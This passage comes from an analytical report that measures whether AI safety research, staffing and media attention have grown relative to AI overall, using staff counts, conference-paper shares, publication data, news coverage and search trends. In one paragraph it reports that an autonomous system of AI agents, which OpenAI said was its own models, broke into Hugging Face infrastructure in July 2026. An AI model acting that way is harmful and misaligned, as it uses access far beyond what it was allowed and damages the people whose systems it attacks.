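A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who do safety research without using that label or joining such a group. The researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names, and estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. McAleese agreed with the first point. He wrote that his data wouldn't include someone who splits their time between testing language models on benchmarks and developing new alignment methods.

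There is overcounting too. McAleese gave 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose research ranges across ethics and the humanities. A staff member there suggested that perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant to governing the most powerful AI systems, and expected the same problem at other broad institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese said he had tried to count only the safety-focused fraction of each institute but might have set that fraction too high in some cases.

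Another commenter noticed that the revisions always go up. McAleese's 2022 dataset listed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while his 2025 dataset lists more than 100 for the same year. If that pattern continues, the commenter argued, the current figure is probably an undercount of 50–100%, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese attributed the revisions to a longer list of organisations and a new way of assigning staff to past years. The new assignment method affects only past figures, so it is no reason to think the 2025 figure is too low.

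As with the tallies of grants, an undercount needn't distort the trend if McAleese missed about the same proportion of people each year. The proportion of academics he missed may have changed, though, because academics can take up safety research without any new organisation appearing.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

The count of 373 safety staff comes from Glass.ai, which the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson turned to after the AI companies declined to give her figures. Her column in Mint describes a broad definition of safety work, which included protecting AI systems from attack and keeping users from spiralling into psychosis as well as aligning models with human values. Glass.ai considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people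 may not have been employees, so the 3% figure may not be a true share.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined OpenAI in calling the estimates too low, but all three declined to give their own. xAI didn't respond. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that all its key teams worked on safety. If the 11,000 employees at the four companies each spent 5% of their time on safety, their combined effort would be 550 FTEs, more than the whole Glass.ai count. But a company with almost any number of dedicated safety staff could make the same claim, and nobody can test it without figures.

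The McAleese and Glass.ai counts don't show how fast safety staff grew at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, because neither has an earlier figure made in the same way. McAleese put Anthropic at 40 safety researchers in 2025, and Glass.ai found 119 about half a year later, in March 2026. Some of that threefold difference may be real growth, since Anthropic was hiring quickly. But McAleese counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), a much narrower group than the one Glass.ai searched for. His total for all three companies was only 105 FTEs, including governance staff.

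### Did OpenAI's safety staff shrink?

OpenAI is the most likely place to find an absolute fall in safety staff. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. It disbanded the team in May 2024. OpenAI also had a Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that this team lost two leaders in less than a year, and that OpenAI then spread the team's work across several others.

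When a team closes, its members may carry on with the same work elsewhere. The safety leaders who left or changed jobs at OpenAI went to several different places. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* describes the move of Andrea Vallone, one of the leaders in the table.

| Person and former role at OpenAI | What happened | Still working on safety? |
|---|---|---|
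| Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment | Left in May 2024, later joined Anthropic | Yes |
| Aleksander Mądry, head of Preparedness | Reassigned in July 2024 to AI reasoning | Apparently not |
| John Schulman, alignment lead | Left in August 2024 for Anthropic, then joined the startup Thinking Machines | Unclear after the second move |
| Lilian Weng, safety lead | Left in November 2024, later joined Thinking Machines | Unclear |
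| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Mądry's successor | Moved in 2025 to healthcare applications | Mostly not |
| Andrea Vallone, founder of the Model Policy research team | Left for Anthropic's alignment team | Yes |

OpenAI lost safety staff in all six cases, at least until it filled the posts. The field lost nobody when Leike and Vallone went to Anthropic. Reassigning Mądry and Candela reduced the number of people working on safety, even though OpenAI's total headcount stayed the same. A tally of resignations would therefore include Leike and Vallone, who still work on safety, and leave out Mądry and Candela.

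More departures followed in 2026. In February, Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered those of Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who objected to the company's advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic. In the autumn, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports, and called the companies' current path unacceptable. According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers at about the same time.

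That makes twelve people, counting the six in the table. On McAleese's figures, the field added about 140 to 230 FTEs a year from 2022 to 2025. Even if all twelve had left the field for good, that would be less than a tenth of one year's growth. The effect on OpenAI could be much greater. McAleese put its technical safety staff at 15 in 2025, and three people would be a fifth of that. They would be a much smaller share of the broader group that Glass.ai looked for.

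News coverage exaggerates such losses because it reports prominent resignations but not ordinary hires. Headcounts understate them because they count an experienced research leader and a new graduate as one FTE each. OpenAI could have replaced everyone in the table and still be worse at safety research than before. Robinson complained about the companies' culture, which could get worse even as their safety teams grew.

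McAleese's dataset can't show whether OpenAI's safety staff shrank, because it lists the company at 15 technical FTEs in every year from 2016 and so doesn't reflect the end of Superalignment. It does record when whole organisations stop technical work. Three organisations with a combined 25 FTEs did so in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an alignment group at New York University. MIRI then reappears on the non-technical list with five people in advocacy, so part of this loss was a change of strategy.

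OpenAI's statement that its safety teams were growing and the suspicion that they are smaller than in early 2024 may both be true. Settling the question would require counts of staff doing the same kind of work before and after Superalignment closed.

### How fast did the companies grow?

Anthropic has the clearest record of total staff. Its workforce more than tripled during 2023, from 85 to 300. Headcount increased more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and 30 September 2026, according to an amended filing for its stock market listing that Rai reported on in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Safety staff could have quadrupled over that period and still become a smaller share of the workforce.

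Rai gives no absolute number, but other figures from the prospectus allow a rough estimate. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months. Dividing total revenue by revenue per employee gives 5,000 employees. The true figure is probably higher, because revenue over the full twelve months must have been more than $33 billion.

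By McAleese's original estimate of 400 FTEs, the whole safety field was nearly five times the size of Anthropic at the start of 2023. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than four times as many employees as McAleese had found in the field a year earlier. Even if the field had doubled in that year, Anthropic would still have been more than twice its size. But Anthropic started very small and became one of the most successful companies in the industry, so few workforces of any kind would have kept up with its growth.

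The figures for its rivals are weaker. An anonymous blog post, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), repeats a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, so this figure is secondhand and describes a plan rather than actual hiring. Olson's column puts Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000, but a single figure can't show how fast it grew.

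### Sales staff and researchers

AI companies once employed mostly people who built models, but they now also employ many people to sell products. The invented numbers below show how that hiring can lower the share of a company's staff who work on safety.

| | First year | Third year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Other researchers | 260 | 500 | 1.9 |
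| Sales, product and all other staff | 700 | 3,400 | 4.9 |
| All staff | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| Safety as a share of all staff | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| Safety as a share of researchers | 13.3% | 16.7% | 1.25 |

Safety staff fell as a share of the company's employees but rose as a share of its researchers. If the concern is that companies are making AI more powerful faster than they are making it safe, the share of researchers is the better measure, because hiring salespeople doesn't directly make models more capable, although sales do help fund research.

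Hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI has shifted toward sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorized the jobs that AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Part of the rise came from technical jobs helping customers adopt AI, such as engineers who work inside a client's business. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, so safety research accounted for at most those shares.

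Job openings are a poor measure of staff numbers, though. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none, and that a team with twenty openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. The categories are also a matter of judgement. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, put sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI but only 6% at DeepMind, which can leave selling to the rest of Google. Safety's share of all staff is therefore hard to compare between companies, because two companies with identical research departments would have different shares if only one had its own sales force.

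The companies don't publish how many of their researchers work on safety and how many work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), which would be the obvious comparison. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* examines their publications, but these reflect what the companies choose to release as well as whom they employ. The only available growth rate comes from a commenter on McAleese's post, who suggested, based on another chart, that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40% a year.

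If the number of capabilities researchers grew by 30% to 40% a year, technical safety research fell behind. McAleese's data show technical safety staff growing by 16%, 21% or 26% a year, depending on the method and period. At 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall by 7% a year if the latter grew by 30% (1.21 / 1.30 = 0.93), and by 14% a year if they grew by 40%. The 40% growth in the whole safety field would keep pace, but it comes largely from policy and advocacy staff, who aren't comparable with people training models. The evidence is weak because it rests on one informal reading of a chart, but it does at least compare researchers with researchers.

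A better denominator may come from job advertisements. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* uses a trained classifier to find jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI in American postings from January 2010 to February 2026. This excludes people who only use AI at work, who inflate many counts of "AI jobs". To measure safety's share, someone would have to identify the safety roles in the same postings. The result would still describe only American demand for workers, and much of the safety field is in Britain.

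Even a perfect headcount would miss the work that AI now does. Anthropic reported in its filing that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also uses Claude to run experiments and automate safety audits. If AI tools speed up capabilities research more than safety research, safety work will fall behind even if safety's share of a company's staff stays the same.

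## Is safety a growing or shrinking part of AI research?

Safety makes up a growing part of published AI research. Its share of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, and its share of a much wider collection of AI articles nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. Papers are easier to count than staff, but they are only a rough measure of how much safety work people do, especially at AI companies, which keep much of their research private.

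### Papers at the leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, use each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is meant for risks from the most advanced models and from models that pursue the wrong goals, so a paper on racial bias in lending software would belong under ethics and fairness. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

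| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew by a factor of 111, and their share of all papers grew by a factor of about 25. By the growth-factor rule, the total number of papers must have grown by a factor of 111 / 25, or about 4.4, which matches the rise from 2,701 to 11,979.

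The 2026 count covers only two of the three conferences because NeurIPS hadn't yet taken place. Those two had already accepted more safety papers than all three did in 2025, so the full-year count will be higher still. Safety's share of accepted papers should change less, because it is similar at all three conferences.

The 25-fold figure is sensitive to small errors because it starts from nine papers. If the language model missed another nine in 2019, the share that year was 0.67% and has since risen about 12-fold. Starting from 2022, just before the boom, gives a more reliable figure. Since then, the number of safety papers has grown 21-fold and their share nearly ninefold.

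Growth in safety's share of AI research seems to be slowing, but mostly because the base is larger. The share rose 172% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, or by 2.6, 1.9 and 2.3 percentage points.

Accepted papers also reflect reviewers' tastes. The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout, so laxer standards didn't cause the overall growth. But reviewers may have become more welcoming to safety papers in particular, in which case safety's share of submissions rose by less than its share of acceptances.

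### Growth from outside the safety community

The researchers also looked for links between these papers and the safety community by searching the opening pages and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve had one.

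| | 2019 | 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 2,701 | 11,979 | 4.4 |
| Safety papers with a link | 5 | 150 | 30 |
| Safety papers with no link found | 4 | 804 | 201 |
| Linked papers as a share of all accepted papers | 0.19% | 1.3% | 6.8 |
| Linked papers as a share of safety papers | 56% | 16% | 0.3 |

The safety community published 30 times as many papers, and its share of all AI research grew. Its share fell only within safety research, because people outside the community increased their output even faster. Someone who saw only the last row might think the community was in decline.

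Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019, but the share still fell if that year is left out. About 600 safety papers had a link over the whole period, including 150 from 2026. That leaves about 450 out of 1,329, or roughly a third, for the earlier years combined. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure to about 167 papers, which is still less than a fifth. Newer safety organisations may also be missing from the list, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

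"Safety community" is used loosely here, since the list includes large AI companies. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, while the next most frequent philanthropic funder, the LTFF, appears in 10. Growth from outside the community therefore makes safety research less dependent on a single donor. Some of that growth probably comes from the academics whom McAleese's count of safety staff left out.

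### ETO's broader count

ETO's estimate that safety makes up about 2% of AI research is based on about 1.2 million English-language AI articles published between 2017 and 2022, far more than the conference study covered. Over those years, safety research grew 315% while AI research as a whole grew 121%, so safety's share rose by a factor of nearly 1.9. The 2% figure doesn't show this rise because it is an average over all six years.

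The average also moves slowly from one edition to the next, because each edition drops one year and adds another. The first edition covered about 30,000 safety articles, and the next, for 2018 to 2023, covered about 45,000. The latest, for 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 AI articles with a medical application in the same period, or roughly 10% of all AI research. The AI total must therefore be about 2 million, which would put safety's share at just under 3%.

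Some of the apparent rise from 2% since the first edition could come from revisions to ETO's data. A later version of ETO's *Research Almanac* counts 1.34 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022, 12% more than an earlier version counted for the same years.

ETO defines safety research as work to make AI systems do what they are supposed to do in real use, with few harmful side effects. The definition covers explainability, undesired bias, testing, user training and resistance to corrupted data, as well as alignment with human values. Making sure a self-driving car doesn't hit anyone would count. ETO leaves out most work on privacy, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, and research agendas.

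To apply this definition, analysts at CSET labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules for guessing whether an article was about safety, kept the rules with at least 74% precision, and used them to label a much larger set of articles for training a classifier. The rules relied mostly on keywords, but ETO also mentions publication year. If the rules treated newer articles as more likely to be about safety, the classifier may have learned to do the same, which would exaggerate growth. The size of any such effect is unclear.

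The global share also depends on which countries publish the most. Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers between 2017 and 2021 but only 1% of Chinese ones. Suppose two countries with those shares publish equal amounts of AI research, so that safety's overall share is 3%. If safety's share then rises in both countries, to 6% and 1.5%, but the second country now publishes four-fifths of the research, the overall share falls to 2.4%. Safety research grew by 365% in China and 66% in the United States between 2019 and 2024, but ETO's *Documentation* warns against reading too much into figures for China because the data leave out articles published only in Chinese.

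### Why 2% and 8.3% don't make a trend

ETO's figures and the conference study's shouldn't be combined to measure a trend, because they differ even over the years both cover. From 2019 to 2022, 114 of the 16,042 papers the conferences accepted were about safety, or 0.7%, about a third of ETO's 2% for 2017–2022. Comparing ETO's 2% with the conference study's 8.3% for 2026 would suggest that safety's share had quadrupled, which is less than half the ninefold rise the conference study found between 2022 and 2026.

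Part of this difference comes from definitions, because the conference study puts fairness and explainability in other classes. The two sources also cover different publications. ETO includes a large amount of applied work, such as medical AI, that rarely appears at the three conferences. Joining the two series would require running the same classifier on both sets of papers.

The definition of safety research can change the direction of the trend as well as the level. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted papers at leading AI conferences on "responsible AI", a broad category that includes privacy and fairness. The number rose 29%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. The total number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew 35% that year. If the total at the conferences in Stanford HAI's count grew at the same rate, responsible AI's share fell by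 about 4%, while safety's share on the narrow definition nearly tripled in the same year.

Yet responsible AI gained 286 papers that year and safety gained 269. The growth rates differ so much only because responsible AI started with nearly ten times as many papers.

Safety research probably fell behind research on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, while gaining on AI research overall. ETO counted more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886%. Safety research grew more slowly than that in all of the ten countries that publish the most of it except India.

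### What the companies publish

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to measure safety's share of the leading companies' research. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. He gave only the titles to Google's Gemini, which estimated the probability that each publication was about safety. He then classified each publication as safety or not and fitted a curve for each company.

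Safety's share of posts rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed this reputation mostly to its work around 2023. Anthropic may still have published more safety research each year, because safety's share would also fall if its other posts increased faster.

Anthropic's research priorities may not have changed as much as its blog did. Finke suggested that the people working on products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might just have become more vocal, which would lower safety's share of posts without taking anyone away from safety research. A commenter on the forum version of his post also pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't searched and agreed he would need to add. With only 86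 posts over five years, a modest number of missing ones could flatten the trend.

Another commenter argued that public data can't answer the question, because the companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company completes 20 safety projects and 100 capabilities projects in a year. It publishes all the safety projects and half of the capabilities projects, so safety makes up 29% of its published research but only 17% of all its research. Some years later, it completes 30 safety projects and 200 capabilities projects, and publishes all the safety projects but only 30 of the capabilities projects. Safety's share of published research has risen to 50%, even though its share of all research has fallen to 13%.

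There is some evidence that companies have become more secretive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It found signs of a general fall in public research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. Stanford HAI reports that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold their training code and dataset sizes. Hiding capabilities research makes safety's share look larger, so growing secrecy could explain some of the rise that Finke found at OpenAI, but not the fall at Anthropic.

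The same problem affects comparisons between companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', after dividing credit for joint papers according to the number of authors. Companies may not put a larger share of their effort into safety, though, since they have more commercial reason than universities to withhold their other research. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

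### Do more papers mean more safety work?

Paper counts measure output, which can grow much faster than effort. The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew more than 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's estimate of full-time safety staff grew less than threefold. Researchers outside his count wrote many of the extra papers, but some of the growth may come from people publishing the same kind of work in a different venue.

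Safety researchers used to publish much of their work informally. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes a collection that included 707 full papers from the main preprint server and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. If some people who once wrote forum posts now submit to conferences, the count of conference papers rises even if they do no more research than before. The count also excludes work that still appears only in blog posts, workshops and reports.

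Researchers can also relabel existing work. Making image classifiers harder to fool, for instance, was an active topic long before the boom, and a researcher can present it as safety work or as better engineering. That choice can affect whether a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts counts a paper as safety research. Researchers have had incentives to choose the safety framing. The *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Applicants had to engage with existing arguments, so some may have changed what they worked on as well as how they described it.

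Relabelling can also correct an earlier undercount. *Unintentional AI safety research* proposes searching AI research outside the safety field for useful findings that safety researchers have overlooked. If there are many such findings, early counts of safety research were too low, and part of the later growth comes from people recognising existing work as safety research.

Many of the 2,328 conference papers could be relabelled older work, judging by their topics. Interpretability accounts for 657 of them, training models to behave as intended for 457, and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs for 298. All three can serve ordinary engineering goals, since a model that follows instructions is also a better product. Only 142 papers cover tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by models, and monitoring, which could hardly be renamed old work because almost no one had published on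 these topics before.

Many of the papers may also do little to prevent severe harm. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers that a former trader new to the field built with Anthropic's model. He came to believe that most of the papers weren't substantive and that academics wrote them to advance their careers. That is one newcomer's impression, but the conference researchers have a similar worry. They wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but gave up because language models judged it poorly and people disagreed. Only nine of the papers they studied are about control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to, and only three are about biological risks.

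People also disagree about which risks matter. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the harms of AI products already in use. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. A researcher worried about human extinction and one worried about bad medical advice could each find most of the same safety papers irrelevant.

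Even so, relabelling and irrelevance would have to be extreme to reverse the conference trend. Suppose that all nine safety papers in 2019 were relevant to severe risks. The total number of papers has grown 4.4-fold, so the share of relevant papers would have fallen only if there were fewer than 40 of them in 2026, or 4% of that year's safety papers. The safety community alone published 150. The threshold would be higher if the classifier missed relevant papers in 2019, but it must have missed about 25, nearly three times as many as it found, for those 150 to be a smaller share than in 2019.

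## Did attention to AI safety fall, or was it diluted by other AI news?

Attention to AI risk has grown during the boom, and there is little sign that other AI news diluted it. Risk took up a larger part of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release and again in the summer of 2026, and the share of all Wall Street Journal articles that covered AI risk rose about 25-fold between 2016 and 2025. The clearest fall is in the US Congress, which heard fewer witnesses on AI in 2025 than in 2023. But most of these figures cover AI risk broadly, including job losses and online fraud. There is much less evidence about attention to the severe harms that most concern AI safety researchers.

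### Three measures of the same coverage

News coverage of AI risk can be measured in at least three ways: the number of articles about it, their share of all AI articles, and their share of all news. The invented numbers below show how much these measures can differ at a single newspaper.

| | First year | Third year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI risk | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| All articles on AI | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
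| All articles | 50,000 | 40,000 | 0.8 |
| AI risk as a share of AI articles | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |
| AI risk as a share of all articles | 0.4% | 2.5% | 6.25 |

Someone who read only the AI coverage would see risk lose half its share to product launches and company results. Someone who read the whole newspaper would come across AI risk about six times as often as before. One equation links the two shares:

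AI risk's share of all news = AI risk's share of AI news × AI's share of all news

In the example, AI risk's share of AI coverage halved, but AI's share of all news rose from 1% to 12.5%, so AI risk's share of all news grew by a factor of 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.25. AI risk can therefore become a smaller share of AI coverage and still take up more of the news, as long as AI coverage grows fast enough.

### News coverage since ChatGPT

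In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and classified 7,787 as AI-risk news. To qualify, an article had to contain at least one of 33 AI terms, such as "machine learning" or "chatbot", and at least one of 139 risk words, such as "danger", "crisis" or "worry". These articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the share increasing especially sharply after 2022. Their number must have risen too, unless the Journal published only about a twenty-fifth as many articles in 2025 as in 2016.

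The search returned many irrelevant articles because the risk word didn't have to refer to AI. One match was a story about Harvard's endowment that mentioned threats to university funding and, separately, the beneficial use of AI. Shen checked 360 articles, the 20 most typical of each of 18 topics. The totals for each topic add up to 165 articles, or 46%, that discussed harm from AI. The sample wasn't random, so the percentage for the whole collection could be quite different. But even if every match in 2016 was relevant, the share of relevant articles had still risen by 2025 as long as more than 4% of that year's matches were relevant (0.31 / 7.70 = 0.04).

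Shen's denominator is all articles, so this series can't show whether risk's share of AI coverage fell. By the equation above, it fell if AI's share of the newspaper grew more than 25-fold. For example, if 1% of articles mentioned AI in 2016, more than 25% would have had to mention it in 2025. That is possible for a business newspaper during an AI boom.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measures the share of AI articles with at least one danger-related "frame", a type of situation that particular words call to mind, such as a warning or a risk. That share rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it, and the warning frame became three times as common. The number of such articles probably rose much more than their share, because AI coverage as a whole was growing. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites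 a review of 30 studies, most of which found a strong increase in reporting on AI. They also found that this reporting was largely positive and focused on economics, which could dilute news about risk.

Severe risks may have gained less attention than everyday ones. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted Swedish articles on AI by the type of risk they discussed. The number of articles on short-term risks rose the most, while the number on long-term risks, such as an existential threat to humanity, rose less. Most articles made no central argument about risk. Coverage of long-term risks could still have grown by a larger factor if it started from a smaller base. The study's chart shows cumulative numbers, so a later loss of interest would appear only as a flatter line.

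*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that 50.9% of articles in its sample of North American news on the negative impacts of AI dealt with societal risks and only 6.7% with existential ones. In Europe, 9.0% dealt with existential risks. If the 6.7% figure also held for the Wall Street Journal in 2025, and 46% of Shen's matches that year were relevant, articles on existential risk would have made up about 0.24% of the newspaper's articles, or roughly one in 400. This estimate combines two unrelated sources, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

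Shen's own classification supports the same conclusion. It matched the topics in the news to seven areas of AI risk, and ten of the 14 topics with enough relevant articles fell at least partly under socioeconomic and environmental harm. None fell under system safety, the area that includes AI pursuing its own goals. The collection does include articles on system safety, such as one about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction, but they don't dominate any topic.

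### Coverage in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. CARMA, a media analysis firm, examined 3,481 articles on AI from July to September, drawn from 500 leading outlets in 44 markets. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), a summary of CARMA's results, reports that 41% of coverage framed AI as a risk or harm, up from 28% in 2025. By September, fear and concern made up 38% of the emotional signals in the articles, exceeding excitement, at 32%, for the first time.

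CARMA also found that coverage of the attack broadened from cybersecurity to AI systems beyond human control. Loss of control is much closer to the usual concerns of AI safety than most of the coverage in Shen's collection.

CARMA measured risk framing as a share of AI coverage, so its figures are evidence against dilution. They don't measure the total amount of coverage, because the 3,481 articles are clearly a selection, at only about seven per outlet over three months. But the share of articles framing AI as a risk rose from 28% to 41%, a factor of 1.46. The number of such articles could have fallen below its 2025 rate only if total AI coverage had shrunk by about a third, which is hard to believe for that summer.

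Much of the change in coverage came from balanced articles, which discussed the benefits and dangers of AI together. Their share rose from 12% in the first half of the year to 32%, while the share of positive articles fell from 47% to 32%. The share of all other articles fell from 41% to 36%, so the coverage didn't simply turn negative.

These figures cover only the quarter right after the attack, and the increase may not last. AI companies also paused some of their work that summer, and CARMA's quarterly totals don't separate the effects of the pauses and the attack.

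Counting articles also doesn't measure how seriously journalists take the risk. Kommersant's *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества*, a review of foreign commentary on warnings about AI, quotes a writer for Der Spiegel who would probably have dismissed such warnings as publicity six months earlier but now found them justified. It also quotes a columnist for The Times who saw naked self-interest in technology billionaires' warnings. Both articles would count equally as coverage of AI risk.

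CARMA's 28% for 2025 and the 44.8% of articles that contained danger frames after ChatGPT's release measure different things, because an article can contain a warning and still present AI mainly as an opportunity. Risk may have been a smaller part of AI coverage in 2024 or 2025 than in 2023, but these two studies don't show whether it was.

### Risk and adoption in company reports

Companies' annual reports allow a more direct test of dilution, because companies write about using AI as well as its risks. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the number of reports mentioning AI risk rose 23-fold, from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025. Their share of all reports rose less, from 2.8% to 41.2% (about 15-fold), because the researchers' collection also grew, from about 1,000 reports to 1,561.

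Between 2020 and 2022, the share of company annual reports that mentioned adopting AI rose from 13.8% to 22.5%, and the share that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% to 4.8%. The gap widened from 11.0 to 17.7 percentage points, but this does not by itself show dilution, because the ratio of risk mentions to adoption mentions hardly changed, at 0.20 in 2020 and 0.21 in 2022. By 2025 the ratio was above 0.73, since fewer than 56.1% of reports mentioned adoption that year. Companies wrote more about AI risk even as they wrote more about using AI. However, annual reports mostly cover risks to the company, many of which have little to do with AI safety.

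### How Google Trends scales searches

Google Trends measures what people search for, but only in relative terms. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number on a topic by the number of all searches in the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100. As Google News Initiative's *Google Trends understanding the data* explains, the highest point on the graph becomes 100. If q is the number of searches on a topic in one month and Q is the number of all searches that month, then

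Trends value = 100 × (q / Q) / (the highest q / Q on the graph)

A value of 100 could therefore stand for a thousand searches or ten million. The value can also fall while searches increase. If searches about AI safety grow by 10% and all searches grow by 20%, the value drops from 100 to 92.

A single large peak makes everything else on the graph look flat. For example, if searches about AI safety jump in March because of a scandal, changes in other months will be hard to see.

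| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches about AI safety, per million searches | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Trends value if the graph ends in February | 50 | 100 | – | – |
| Trends value if the graph ends in April | 1 | 2 | 100 | 4 |

Interest in April is four times as high as in January and twice as high as in February. On the graph, people appear to have lost almost all interest after the scandal. February, previously the peak, now looks like a month with hardly any interest.

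In July 2025, Google announced a partial solution, a programming interface that uses the same scale for every request, so researchers can combine data from separate requests. It still doesn't give absolute numbers (Google, 2025). Its data also goes back only about five years, so it will stop covering ChatGPT's release during 2027.

Percentage increases in searches are even harder to interpret. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. That is over 51 times the earlier level, but the article doesn't give the number of people who searched. Such a specific question was probably rare in August, and the starting value may be unreliable because the random noise Google adds to protect privacy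 is most noticeable for rare searches. Interest in the question very likely rose, but the 5,000% figure doesn't show that it was widespread.

Trends also doesn't count questions people ask chatbots. If people curious about AI switch from search engines to chatbots sooner than everyone else, the Trends value for AI risk will fall even if they ask about it as often as before.

### Who testified to Congress?

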